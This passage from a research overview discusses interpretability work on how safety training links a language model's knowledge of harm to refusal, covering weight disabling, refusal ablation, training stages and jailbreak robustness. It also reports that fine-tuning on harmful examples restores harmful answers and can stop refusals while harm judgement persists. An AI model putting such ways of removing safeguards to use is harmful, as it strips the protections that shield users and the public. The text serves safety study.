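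The models then produced far fewer harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak and kept most of their other abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Extra refusals can't account for the whole effect, because when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text in reply to harmful requests. Disabling weights identified using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about others, such as hate speech. The models could still identify harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

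Removing the ability to write harmful answers did less damage to other abilities in chat models than in base models. To see when this separation between abilities appears, Orgad and colleagues repeated the experiment on successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the separation depended mostly on refusal and disappeared when they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, it remained even with refusal disabled. Preference training thus seems to reorganise how the model produces harmful answers, rather than only changing its opening words.

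Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. However, they didn't find the same separation in a Mistral chat model without explicit safety training, once they disabled its refusals. Fine-tuning the altered models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, so much of the dangerous knowledge must still have been there. The result therefore doesn't show that safety training removes this knowledge.

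### What a feature of alignment can be

The evidence best supports the view that safety training connects a model's existing knowledge of harm to refusal. Base models already represent harmful subjects and can refuse, but they refuse harmful requests much less reliably than chat models do. With many training methods, the new connection mainly affects the first words of the reply. Training also builds some things the base model may lack, such as a general signal for harmful user requests, so it is more accurate to say that the ingredients existed before training than that the whole mechanism did.

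A "feature of alignment" can mean an activation that safety training has given a new role in deciding whether the model refuses. The activation may have existed long before that training and may have other uses. Chen and colleagues, for example, found neurons that affect both safety and helpfulness. To show that a feature fits this definition, researchers need to compare what activates it and what it affects before and after safety training.

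Later training can also stop these activations from causing refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that a model still judged harm after fine-tuning stopped it from refusing, so an active harm feature does not guarantee that the model's safety training still works.
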